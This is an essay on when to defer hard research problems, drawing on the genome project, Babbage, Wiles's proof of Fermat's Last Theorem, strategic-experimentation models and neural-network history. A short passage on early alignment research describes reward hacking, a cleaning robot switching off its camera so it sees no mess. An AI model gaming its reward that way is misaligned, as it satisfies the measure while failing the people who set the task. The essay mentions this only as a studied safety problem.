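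- By November 2002 the cost was below 9 cents, and in April 2003 the project declared the sequence complete.

Reading 3 billion units once costs $750 million at 25 cents a unit and $270 million at 9 cents. Pilots that cost far more per unit were therefore cheap if they brought this drop in cost forward by even a year or two.

The order of work was only part of the reason the Human Genome Project succeeded. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* says the project sequenced less than 15 per cent of the genome in its first 11 years, until competition from the company Celera made it speed up. The figure was low partly because the committee had wanted to put off sequencing. But the public project and Celera announced draft sequences in June 2000, which suggests that the public project could have moved faster once its pilots were done.

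Celera also skipped much of the mapping. It cut the whole genome into small pieces and used computers to put them back together, though it drew on the public project's data too. Later projects mostly worked in a similar way, so the detailed physical maps lost value sooner than the committee expected. By then, the genetic maps had helped people find disease genes.

The committee's advice to study simpler organisms held up better. A yeast or a worm has a far smaller genome, and people could compare its genes with human ones. This work also attracted good scientists. Olson doubts that Robert Waterston and John Sulston, who became leaders of the project, would have committed to sequencing human DNA without the chance to sequence their favourite worm first.

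The 15-year timetable was a response to expected criticism rather than a forecast. Olson says James Watson, a discoverer of DNA's structure, chose it because critics would call a ten-year project late almost at once, while a 20-year project would sound premature. The committee had no idea what sequencing would cost, because it was relying on methods that nobody had invented. The budget of $200 million a year was small enough to survive annual reviews and large enough to spread across many states. The plan could work despite this guesswork because the managers kept revising it. *The Human Genome Project* reports that they replaced their first five-year plan after three years, when the tools had improved faster than expected.

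### Babbage's unfinished engine

Donald Michie thought the time was not ripe for Charles Babbage, but whether he was right depends on which of Babbage's machines the Admiralty should have expected. Babbage designed his difference engine to produce mathematical tables by repeated addition, and his later analytical engine to follow programs, as a computer does.

Whitson notes in *The Difference Engine* that only an unfinished prototype of Babbage's designs existed during his lifetime. But *The Little Engines That Could've* says that a Swedish father and son completed the Scheutz engine, a simplified version of his earlier design, and that Babbage supported it. In 1991 the Science Museum in London finished the calculating section of one of Babbage's difference engines, working to a precision that Victorian engineers could have achieved. So a machine that made tables was feasible in Babbage's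 time, though a useful general computer probably was not.

In *Timing Technology*, Gwern Branwen discusses Michie's idea that Babbage should have built a working model. Such a prototype can show that an idea works and identify the bottleneck, so that others can work on removing it and build the full machine as soon as they succeed. Branwen suggests that governments might have given transistors a higher priority if Babbage had demonstrated a prototype.

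A prototype helps most when people already know enough to work on the bottleneck it reveals. Relays illustrate this better than transistors, which nobody in 1850 had the physics to make. A relay is a switch that an electric current opens and closes, and telegraph engineers already used relays in Babbage's lifetime. The German engineer Konrad Zuse built a working programmable computer out of them in 1941. If engineers had seen a machine that calculated correctly but far too slowly, one of them might have tried relays decades before Zuse did. Nobody can say how likely that was, and building the machine would have been expensive.

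Babbage's ideas were still sound when later engineers needed them, but people had forgotten them. The genome committee guarded against this kind of loss by recommending a public data centre and a store of DNA samples that any laboratory could use. These cost little compared with the research, and a researcher preparing for an idea that may be decades away needs them even more.

### The fate of early alignment research

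Michie was also one of ten researchers who met at Lake Como in 1972 to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. Powell finds in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* that they predicted risks but put off acting on them until some uncertain future date. Ord also wanted to delay most direct work, but he proposed gathering people and money in the meantime.

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, has provided a partial test of his advice since 2014. Nobody seems to have tracked how all the work from that period turned out, so the evidence comes from a few well-known projects.

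Learning from human preferences, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated in 2017, is the clearest example of early work that kept its value. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better clip. A model learned to predict these choices, and the researchers then trained an AI system to do what the model predicted people would prefer. They used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, and AI companies still use methods based on it.

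This was specific research, published only three years after Ord's essay, and it has been worth far more than a tenth of what the same work would be worth today. This is consistent with his estimate, which was an average for research that might turn out to be on the wrong problem. The researchers had working AI systems to experiment on, which greatly reduced the nearsightedness. Companies had strong commercial reasons to develop something similar anyway, and some safety researchers worry that the method sped up AI by making language models easier to sell.

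Some descriptions of problems have also lasted. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed practical safety problems, with a cleaning robot as the main example. If the robot's designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera. The paper called this "reward hacking." People now worry more about language models than about cleaning robots, but they still use the term and study the problem.

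The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on alignment, had less success. It began a new research programme in 2017, but in 2020 it reported limited progress and said its research leaders were looking for more promising approaches. In 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication, partly because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its earlier mathematical results are still true, but developers don't use them to train today's models.

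Ord took his range of 25 to 35 years from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers. Later forecasts fall on both sides of this range. Counted from 2014, the medians given earlier are 16 years for Metaculus's "general" AI system, 24 for Ord's 2026 forecast and 36 for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, assuming it happens this century. These forecasts define the event differently, so Ord's range could still be about right, or it could be nearly twice as long as it should be.

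His advice holds up fairly well on a shorter timeline. He wanted people to spend about a decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and then do more direct research. That decade ended in 2024. If human-level AI comes in 2030, the people who trained during that decade will have had six years to use their skills on systems close to the real ones. But they would have had less to build on if everyone had taken his advice literally and nobody had worked on learning from human preferences in 2017.

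### Ranking early work by decay

These cases suggest a rough order, from the slowest decay to the fastest.

| Kind of early work | What kept its value | What lost value or found little use |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The human genome sequence | Detailed physical maps |
| General tools | mRNA vaccine methods | The sequencing machines of the 1990s |
| Trained people | Worm geneticists who moved to human DNA | Specialists in a method that nobody uses any more |
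| Problem statements | Reward hacking | Questions that turn out to rest on a mistake |
| Specific solutions | The two prolines in the spike | The research programme of 2017 |

The evidence for this order is weak. Specific solutions probably belong at the bottom, because a small change in the problem can make them useless, but the order of the other four is mostly a guess. General tools could be near the top or bottom depending on what counts as a tool, because equipment goes out of date much faster than the knowledge of how to build it. Trained people can adapt to new problems, but they also retire or take other jobs.

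The categories are also easier to apply in hindsight. Learning from human preferences began as a specific solution and now looks like a general tool, because it worked for systems its inventors hadn't tried. Anyone who classifies old work this way will find that general tools last, because they will have counted the solutions that lasted as general tools. A fair test would be to classify every project that a funder supported in, say, 1995 from its original proposal, then count how many in each category were still in use thirty years later.

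A researcher choosing what to do now should therefore ask how many of the forms the enabling idea might take would let her use the work. In the running example, raising the decay rate of one-off preparation from 2 to 8 per cent a year lowers its maximum value from 1.5 years of output to about 0.9. If the work suits only a third of the possible forms, its value falls by two-thirds, which is a bigger loss.

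One good candidate for her early work is a record of the ten years of failed attempts on her problem. The people who made them probably remember details they never published. She could spend a few weeks asking them what they tried, what stopped them and what equipment they had, then put the answers and any surviving data where others can find them. Almost any later approach could use that record, and it will be harder to make once those people have retired.

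## Doing other work meanwhile, and knowing when to return

A researcher who defers a problem needs to find other work and notice when to come back. The best-known example is the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who put Fermat's Last Theorem aside as a student and proved it about twenty years later.

### Andrew Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed in 1637 to have a proof, but he never wrote it down. Wiles found the problem in a library book when he was ten, and as a teenager he tried to prove it with the mathematics Fermat would have known. At university he studied the later attempts. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer had proved the theorem for every prime exponent up to 100 except 37, 59 and 67, but nobody had found a fundamentally new approach since.

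Wiles stopped working on Fermat's Last Theorem when he began research at Cambridge in the mid-1970s. He explained in NOVA's *Solving Fermat* that the only techniques available were 130 years old and did not seem to reach the root of the problem, so he could have spent years getting nowhere. His adviser had also recommended that he avoid it, according to the magazine Nautilus.

He worked on elliptic curves instead. These are equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and number theorists want to know which fractions solve them. At Harvard he learned about modular curves, a related kind of curve that mathematicians have many more tools for studying. Then other people changed the problem he had left:

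1. In 1985 Gerhard Frey imagined a solution *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ to Fermat's equation and used it to write down the elliptic curve *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ). Its properties were so strange that he thought no such curve could exist.
2. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that it would contradict the Modularity Conjecture, which ties every elliptic curve with rational coefficients to a modular curve.
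3. Anyone who proved enough of the Modularity Conjecture would therefore prove Fermat's Last Theorem too.

Wiles went back to work on Fermat's Last Theorem after he heard about Ribet's result. He announced a proof in June 1993, but a colleague pointed out a problem that led him to discover an error. He fixed it in September 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor, and published the proof in May 1995.

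Wiles told Raussen (2016), in *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles*, that as a student he had no idea elliptic curves would matter for Fermat's Last Theorem, and called it "a wonderful coincidence". His Abel Prize biography (2016) calls it an "amazing twist of fate". It was luck, but less unlikely than these descriptions suggest, because Fermat himself had studied elliptic curves, and Wiles also worked on Iwasawa theory, which grew out of Kummer's attempt to prove the theorem. Someone working near the centre of number theory has a fair chance of being close to any new approach to its famous problems.

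Wiles was lucky again after he returned to the problem. The Modularity Conjecture has a geometric, an arithmetic and an analytic version, and nobody knew which branch of mathematics would provide the answer. Wiles took the arithmetic route partly because he knew it, and admits that he could have been wrong. In his autobiography for the Shaw Prize, he recalls that after five years he reduced the problem to exactly the kind of question he had studied at Harvard and in his early years at Princeton.

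Wiles showed foresight in judging when to stop working on Fermat's Last Theorem and when to start again. When Frey published his idea, Wiles doubted one of the steps it relied on, so he waited to return until Ribet had proved that step. He could then work on Fermat by trying to prove the Modularity Conjecture. Nobody had any idea how to approach the conjecture, and Wiles knew that the methods he needed might be a century away. But partial results on it would be worthwhile mathematics, whereas years of failed work on Fermat directly might have left him with nothing.

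The case shows that deferring a problem can work, but not how often it does. Nobody has counted the mathematicians who put a famous problem aside and never had a reason to go back.

### The cost of changing fields

Wiles could return quickly because the new approach used what he already knew. Most people who change subject have a harder time. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how much harder in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), using millions of scientific papers from five decades, along with US patents. They scored how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals she cited in a new paper with those she had cited in her earlier work. A score of 0 means she cited the same journals in the same proportions, and a score of 1 means the two sets had no journal in common.

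They then measured how often a paper was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. About 7 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were, compared with about 2 per cent of those furthest from it. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the decades.

This comparison alone can't show that moving causes the drop, since people may change subject because their work is going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at moves prompted by outside events. When a journal retracts a paper, researchers who relied on it may have to change subject, and in 2020 COVID-19 drew in scientists from many distant fields. They found a penalty in both cases, so poor work beforehand is unlikely to explain all of it. Still, these researchers weren't assigned to fields at random. Citations also measure attention, and a newcomer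 may get less of it because nobody in the field knows her.

A researcher who leaves for a distant subject may face this penalty both when she leaves and when she returns. Wiles's return to Fermat was probably a small move by this measure, since he could keep using much of the same literature.

A researcher has good reasons to accept some penalty. Other work can pay her salary and teach her skills, and a neighbouring field may produce the idea she is waiting for. If she is stuck, she might not have written many papers by staying, so those papers are a poor standard of comparison.

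### Three ways to spend the wait

Neighbouring research best helps her return to the problem. It can raise the chance that the idea arrives, it puts her among people who will hear about it early, and it keeps her partly ready with no extra effort. Suppose that in the running example it keeps her two-thirds ready, which would be worth two years of output when the idea comes. If the idea has a 5 per cent chance of coming this year, her readiness is worth a tenth of a year's output under the upkeep rule. She should then prefer neighbouring research unless unrelated work would produce more than a tenth of a year's extra output.

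This depends on the researcher choosing the right neighbouring field. If the new approach to Fermat's Last Theorem had come from analysis, Wiles's knowledge of elliptic curves would have helped him far less. The neighbouring field may also lack the same tool as her own, which would leave her stuck on both problems.

General skills, such as statistics, programming or building instruments, are safer when she can't guess what form the idea will take. If they save her one year on any approach, they are worth as much as specialised preparation that saves three years but has only a one-in-three chance of suiting the idea. They also make her better at other work. But they do little to make the idea arrive sooner, and if she becomes a statistician in another department, she may not hear of it for years.

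She will be slowest to return if she does unrelated work, including work mainly for the money. Such work doesn't affect when the idea comes, and she will face the full pivot penalty while she catches up with the field. It is still the best choice if she is much better at it, or if being ready would help her little. She can make returning easier by saving enough to take a year off from other duties later, and by asking a friend in the field to tell her when something changes. Even Wiles, a professor of number theory, heard the news from a friend.

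### Noticing that the time has come

Hamming observed that great scientists keep ten to twenty important problems in mind, which raises the chance that at least one will soon become feasible. If each problem has a 5 per cent chance of becoming feasible this year, and the chances are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten will do so, and a 64 per cent chance with twenty. Someone with a long list therefore regularly has something to act on, while someone who watches a single problem may wait decades and lose the habit of checking.

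Hamming kept Friday afternoons for thinking about the larger questions in his field, which he counted as 10 per cent of his time. If he had divided that time equally among twenty problems he was watching, each would have taken half a per cent of his working time. He noticed that colleagues who worked with their office doors closed got more done from day to day, but ten years later were working on slightly the wrong things. He admitted he couldn't prove that closing the door caused this.

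*Lessons from Ed Boyden*, a set of notes on the neuroscientist's interviews, describes his search for failed approaches worth revisiting once new tools or discoveries have changed the conditions. The MIT Media Lab podcast notice *Ed Boyden on "How to invent game-changing technologies"* adds that he prefers reading old science to new science. In expansion microscopy, one of his inventions, his group embeds tissue in a gel that swells in water, so that an ordinary microscope can show details that were too small to see before. Physicists had studied how such gels swell since the 1970s, decades before his group used them on brain tissue.

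*Timing Technology* similarly advises investors to keep revisiting earlier failures whose time may have come. Wiles did this on a small scale when he repaired his proof by combining some of his previous attempts with new results. Nobody seems to have counted how many revived ideas fail a second time, so the successes don't show that old failures are better bets than new ideas. However, old failures take little effort to check if someone recorded why they failed.

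A researcher can also use that record to decide what to watch for. She can write down what stopped each attempt, what would have to change, and what she will do if it changes. If a component is missing, the trigger for returning can be a number. Suppose a sensor's noise halves every two years and has to fall to a sixteenth of its present level, which will take eight years. If she needs two years to prepare, she should set the trigger at an eighth of the present level, which the noise will reach in year six.

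A researcher can't set a numerical threshold for a missing concept, but she can describe what the concept would have to do. In 1975 Wiles could not have known to wait for someone to use elliptic curves, but he could have written "return when someone connects Fermat's Last Theorem to a central problem in modern number theory", and Ribet's proof would have met that condition.

Even a good trigger will often be wrong. Suppose the hazard rate is 5 per cent, and her trigger has a 90 per cent chance of firing in a year when the field opens and a 10 per cent chance in a year when it doesn't. Only about a third of its alarms will be real. If she runs a month's test after each alarm, the false ones will take up two or three working days a year on average, but they could ruin her if she leaves her job each time. She should also set a date for reviewing the triggers themselves, because the idea may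 arrive in a form that none of them describes.

### Early signs in the publication record

A computer can watch far more fields than a person can. *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (Davis, Busse and colleagues, 2025) gives the method behind the breakthrough forecasts that Willis, one of the team, described. The team took papers from PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, and grouped those that other papers tend to cite together. They repeated this for every year from 1981 to 2017, using only the papers that existed by that year, so they could follow the 21 past breakthroughs as they developed.

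Townson (2026) explains in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?* that the best single sign of a coming breakthrough was the share of a topic's papers that were new since the year before. Topics on the way to a breakthrough also merged with other topics more often than usual. Journal prestige was little help, since papers on 135 ordinary topics appeared in journals with higher average citation rates than papers on the breakthroughs did.

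The one known false alarm among the 18 signals from 1994 to 1997 was for a group of painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, which includes Vioxx and Celebrex. Five years after American regulators approved Vioxx, researchers linked it to serious heart and circulation problems, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Celebrex is still on sale with a warning. Willis concedes that a funder who trusted the signal might have wasted a lot of money, but points out that so would one who trusted the experts of the time. The method detects scientists' enthusiasm, which can be misplaced even when they all share it.

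One false alarm in 18 is a very good record, but the test was retrospective and the signal does not show when the breakthrough will come. Willis reports an average warning of five years, while the NIH, which has built a tool on the method, gives a range of two to twelve. A related study, *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, looks for topics likely to produce new treatments. Many of its signals appear thirteen or more years ahead, which could help someone waiting for a new drug rather than a scientific breakthrough.

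The tool is also much too selective for most people who are waiting. It flags four or five topics a year out of roughly 50,000, so a given topic has about a one-in-10,000 chance of being flagged in any year. The researcher in the running example puts her own chance of an enabling idea at 5 per cent, about 500 times higher. Most fields that become workable will never look like future Nobel Prize topics, so she learns almost nothing if the tool doesn't flag hers. She could still use the underlying measure by counting each year how many new papers cite the old attempts on her problem and which fields those papers come from.

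### How returns fail

The most common failure is probably never returning to the problem, though people who forget a problem leave no record of it. A researcher takes on students, equipment and committee work, and each success elsewhere makes it harder to leave. Suppose she has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing the wish or the freedom to go back. If the idea's hazard rate is also 5 per cent, she has only an even chance of still being available when it comes. If she allows for her doubts about the hazard rate, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. A plan to return in a few decades is therefore worth less than half of what it would be worth if she were certain to remain available. She can improve the odds that someone will return to the problem by giving her notes and triggers to somebody younger.

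Others return to find the field already crowded. Hamming repeated a story, which he could not vouch for, that physicists at Berkeley had collected data that would have revealed nuclear fission but were too busy building more equipment to analyse them. Scientists in Europe found it first. Publication data give little warning of this, because the signal consists largely of other scientists entering the field. The signal for leptin, for example, came too late for anyone hoping to find the gene, although there was still plenty to discover about the hormone.

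A crowded field is bad for her career but not for progress on the problem. If she mainly wanted to see the problem solved, and able people are now working on it, she may do more good by continuing her current work.

When a problem has a deadline, a trigger that comes too late can make the whole effort useless. If a defence takes five years to develop, a researcher needs a sign that comes at least five years before the threat. Signs that early are usually vague, so she will have to accept more false alarms. There may be no such sign, as Yudkowsky feared would be the case with a sudden jump in AI ability, and then she has to start without one.

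## Dividing effort across researchers and funders

A researcher who defers a problem often assumes somebody else will keep working on it. If everyone assumes this, the idea that would make the problem feasible may never come.

Suppose ten researchers could each add half a percentage point to the idea's yearly hazard rate by giving it a tenth of their time, and nobody else is looking for it. The idea would be worth ten years of output to each of them, and they discount at 3 per cent a year. The upkeep formula gives one researcher's expected gain, net of the time she gives up.

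| | The other nine work on it | The other nine defer |
|---|---|---|
| She works on it | 5.0 years | −1.4 years |
| She defers | 6.0 years | 0 years |

She is better off deferring, whatever the others do. But if all ten defer, each gets nothing instead of five years of output.

If ten people all start work on a problem, they may waste most of their effort by doing the same thing. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many scientific problems, and many ways of attacking them, are public knowledge, so people can easily crowd into the same approach. If that approach has a 20 per cent chance of working, ten people who copy each other still have about a 20 per cent chance. If they instead try ten independent approaches with the same odds, the chance that at least one works is 89 per cent, though the tenth adds less than three percentage points.

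### Trying several approaches at once

The economist Richard Nelson studied this problem for the US Air Force. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued for parallel projects when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, sets out an example that Nelson published in 1961:

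1. A prototype of a new fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months.
2. There is a 40 per cent chance that tests show a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish.
3. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months.
4. If the Air Force builds several prototypes, it finishes a good one if it has one.

The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month the aircraft takes.

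| Plan | Average cost | Average time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90m | 58 months | $148m |
| Two at once | $88m | 51 months | $139m |
| Three at once | $91m | 46 months | $137m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80m | 66 months | $146m |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Three are best once the cost of delay is included. Scherer added the last row, in which the Air Force builds a second prototype only if the first is poor. This plan beats all the parallel plans if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Duplication therefore makes much more sense when people need the result soon than when they can wait.

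The American atomic bomb programme was in a great hurry. According to Scherer, it began with five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The ranking of the methods by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The programme cancelled the centrifuge, which had been one of the favourites, but other countries later made it work.

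Nelson's calculation assumes that the designs fail independently. In a field that isn't ready, they may all fail because they need the same missing tool. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the tool is missing, and that each design has a 20 per cent chance of success if the tool is available. Ten designs then have a 45 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If each had the same overall chance of 10 per cent but failed independently, the figure would be 65 per cent.

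### Waiting for other people's results

The Air Force could decide for everyone, but researchers mostly decide for themselves and read each other's results. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, model this situation as follows:

1. Each researcher divides her time between safe work, worth *s* a year, and a risky field that is either good for everyone or bad for everyone.
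2. In a good field, someone working full time has successes at an average rate of *λ* a year, and her work is worth *g* a year on average, which is more than *s*. A bad field never produces anything.
3. Everyone sees what everyone else does. The first success proves that the field is good, and they all move into it.
4. Until then, each year of failed work lowers *p*, their shared estimate of the chance that the field is good.

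A researcher on her own should stop when *p* falls to

*μs* / ((*μ* + 1)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*),

where *μ* is the discount rate divided by *λ*. A group of *N* researchers who want the best total result should carry on until *p* falls to

*μs* / ((*μ* + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*).

Suppose that a good field is worth twice as much as safe work, and that *λ* and the discount rate are both 3 per cent, so *μ* is 1. A lone researcher should stop when the probability that the field is good falls to one-third, and a group of ten should stop when it falls to one-twelfth. If that probability starts at one-half, the lone researcher should give up after 23 years without success, and the group after 80 person-years, which takes eight years. The lone researcher would then abandon a good field half the time, and the group would do so 9 per cent of the time.

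Keller and colleagues show that if all ten researchers each act in their own interest and behave alike, they stop at one-third, as one person would. Adding people to the field does not increase the total work they do before giving up. When *p* is close to one-twelfth, another year of work is still worth its cost to the group, but the researcher who does it bears the whole cost and gets a tenth of the benefit.

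*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) shows that this result depends partly on assuming that people respond only to the current value of *p* and ignore how others have behaved. Researchers can do better if they can stop cooperating with anyone who shirks. But according to Hoelzemann and Klein's *Bandits in the lab* (2021), the best they can achieve in this version is for everyone to work full time until *p* reaches one-third and then stop. They do their 23 years of work in a little over two years, but still give up too soon.

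In this model a single success settles the question, which is rare in science. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) allows a success to be a hint rather than proof. Having colleagues then encourages a researcher to continue past the point where she would stop if she were alone, because she may find something that persuades them to join in, and she will learn from their work.

Experiments with people give mixed support to the theory. Hoelzemann and Klein had small groups choose between a safe and a risky option. People took the risky option less often when they could learn about it from their partners, particularly at the odds where theory predicts free riding. They also took turns being the only one to experiment. In *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, Brütt (2025) studied pairs in which one person's success paid both. They worked more on a joint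 project when each could see the other's effort, although theory predicts they would work less. Brütt thinks they were setting an example for each other. However, laboratory games have small stakes and don't put anyone's career at risk.

The model also leaves out credit. Scientists reward whoever finds something first, which gives people a reason to start before their rivals. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* concludes that some duplication is worthwhile, but that competing firms may produce too much of it. Science probably has too many people in fields where progress looks imminent and too few in other fields.

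Researchers with poor alternatives are the most likely to stay in an unpromising field. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) find that when two players' safe options differ enough, there is an equilibrium in which the player with the better option experiments less. They suggest this is one reason innovations often come from start-ups rather than market leaders. A field that relies on researchers with poor alternatives may not get the people best suited to the work.

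### Retrying fields at random

In *Timing Technology*, Branwen proposes treating fields that are not yet ready like slot machines with unknown payouts. He borrows Thompson sampling, in which a player picks each machine with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. A funder who thought that three fields had a 70, 25 and 5 per cent chance of being the best would give them 70, 25 and 5 of every hundred grants. A field that keeps failing gets fewer grants, but its share never reaches zero. If fields can become ready without anyone noticing, the funder has to keep trying all of them now and then.

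For an idea that seems good but has failed several times, Branwen suggests retrying after 2.5 years, then after further gaps of 5, 10 and 20 years. This limits the effort wasted if the idea is hopeless, but the fourth retry comes 37.5 years after the original failure. If the field becomes ready in year 18, just after the third retry, nobody tries the idea again for almost 20 years. He also suggests retrying whenever the price of computing falls by a factor of ten, which is better if the field lacks computing power.

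Scherer found that effort should sometimes rise after failures. If each approach has a 5 per cent chance of working and the planner wants a 95 per cent chance of success within six rounds, the cheapest schedule tries 6 approaches in the first round and increases to 17 in the last. Failures don't make his planner more pessimistic, because the planner already knows the odds. For a funder of an unripe field, who has to estimate the odds, a failure is usually a reason for pessimism.

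Thompson sampling works well for someone who can run thousands of trials. A funder whose trials take five years gets eight in a forty-year career, and she would finish none of them if she changed plans every year. Branwen therefore recommends following one plan long enough to see how it works, even if it is probably wrong. Funders and researchers can also work in parallel, so each can stick to one plan while the community tries many.

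The individuals in this arrangement bear most of the risk. A failed start-up can ruin its founder, and most of the gains from a successful one go to other people. Branwen concludes that "rapid progress depends on crazy people". Funders could reduce this dependence by paying people to take the risk. Buchanan, in *In search of the black swans*, reports a proposal by Eric Weinstein, a mathematical physicist at a hedge fund, to promise exceptional young researchers a good job in another field if they fail to solve their hard problem.

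### Neural networks from 1970 to 2012

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with one layer of adjustable connections can't learn some very simple distinctions, and they doubted that more layers would help. Many researchers left the field. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, at Edinburgh, lost faith in neural networks around the time Geoffrey Hinton arrived as his student in 1972. Hinton kept working on them, as did Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan.

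In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, a method for working out how to adjust every connection, could train networks with several layers. Paul Werbos had described the method in his 1974 thesis, but few people had noticed. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from the US mail. The network had just under 10,000 adjustable numbers, learned from 7,291 images and took three days to train. Banks later used similar networks to read cheques.

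Many researchers left neural networks again in the 1990s for methods that were easier to train and had better theory behind them. LeCun himself spent several years mainly on image compression. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research agreed to fund a small programme led by Hinton, which included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. It probably cost at most about a million dollars a year, though universities also paid the researchers' salaries.

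In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest to identify the objects in photographs. All five of their network's guesses were wrong for 15 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26 per cent for the next best team. The network had about 60 million adjustable numbers, about 6,000 times as many as the 1989 network, and learned from 1.2 million images, about 160 times as many. Training took under a week on two graphics cards.

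The field had lacked computing power and data, and other people supplied most of both. Nvidia had developed the cards for computer games. Fei-Fei Li's group had collected the pictures from the web and paid people online to label them. With more money in 1995, neural network researchers could have bought somewhat larger machines, but nothing close to what a student could buy in 2012. A small programme that kept people trained and in touch was therefore a much better use of money than a large one.

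The field might have revived without the Canadian programme. A Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber also trained neural networks on graphics cards, and won a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011. But Schmidhuber too had worked on neural networks through the years when they were unpopular. If everyone had left the field, somebody would probably still have tried the published methods on the new cards eventually, though nobody can say how many years that would have taken.

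The case also shows why the length of a trial matters. On Branwen's schedule, a funder who gave up in 1969 would have tried again in about 1971, 1976, 1986 and 2006. The 2006 trial would have had to last six years to reach the 2012 result. A one-year trial would have produced nothing like it, and the next trial would not come until 2046.

### Long efforts with little to show

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that reason by logic, using many processors at once. It lasted about ten years and cost roughly $400 million. The project trained researchers and produced working machines, but hardly anyone used the machines afterwards, and Branwen calls it a boondoggle. The same money could have funded a programme like the Canadian one, at a million dollars a year, for 400 years.

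Cyc lasted much longer. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing everyday knowledge as logical rules. His staff wrote millions of rules over several decades, and his company found some customers, but Cyc never came close to the general intelligence he had hoped for. Today's language models acquire much of that everyday knowledge from text.

In 1984 many experts would have ranked both of these projects above neural networks. Lenat was as persistent as Hinton, so a funder can't take persistence despite failure as a sign that a field will succeed. She can limit her losses by keeping her funding for each unripe field small until the field gains something it lacked.

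### Money without set goals

In *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature*, the astronomer Avi Loeb (2012) suggests that funding agencies set aside a fixed share of their funds, "say 20%", for centres of excellence whose research nobody has to justify by its expected results. He repeats the figure in the World Economic Forum's *Should research always have clear objectives?*. He offers no calculation for it, and he could make much the same case for 10 or 30 per cent.

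His main evidence is Bell Labs, whose scientists invented the transistor and founded information theory. But a telephone monopoly funded Bell Labs, an arrangement few organisations can copy. Some of the successes he lists also had clear goals. The transistor, for example, came from a group looking for a replacement for vacuum tubes.

Loeb also describes a NASA panel that rejected an X-ray telescope in the early 1960s because it expected to see only stars like the Sun. NASA launched its first X-ray astronomy satellite about a decade later, and astronomers have since found black holes and many other unexpected sources. But the US Air Force had already funded a 1962 rocket flight that found the first X-ray source outside the solar system. The example supports having several independent funders at least as well as it supports giving one funder a 20 per cent reserve.

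Other proposals concern how long funding lasts rather than how it is divided. Buchanan reports that the physicist Lee Smolin wants ten-year fellowships for young researchers, and that the US National Science Foundation and the European Commission already have programmes for high-risk work. He gives no results for those programmes. Results would be hard to interpret because any limited period includes only a few major discoveries, as the physicist Didier Sornette told him. A programme with a 2 per cent chance of a major discovery each year has an 82 per cent chance of producing none in ten years. For a programme with half that annual chance, the figure is 90 per cent, so ten years without a discovery are very weak evidence of which programme a funder has.

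Better evidence comes from a 2011 study by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, which compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute supports American biomedical scientists for renewable terms of several years and lets them change direction. After their appointment, its scientists published about 40 per cent more papers than the comparison group, and nearly twice as many among the most cited 1 per cent. They also published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

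But the institute chose its scientists and gave them more money as well as more freedom, so the comparison can't fully separate these effects. The scientists were also already successful, so they are a poor guide to people who stay in a field that most others have left. Nobody seems to have tested whether a funder does better by putting 20 per cent of its money into open-ended research than by putting in 5 or 40 per cent.

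For unripe fields, the cost of sustaining one may be a better starting point than a percentage of the budget. A funder with $100 million a year could support twenty programmes the size of the Canadian one with Loeb's 20 per cent, or five with 5 per cent. She would not need to know which field will become feasible, but she would have to accept that most of them probably won't while she is in charge.
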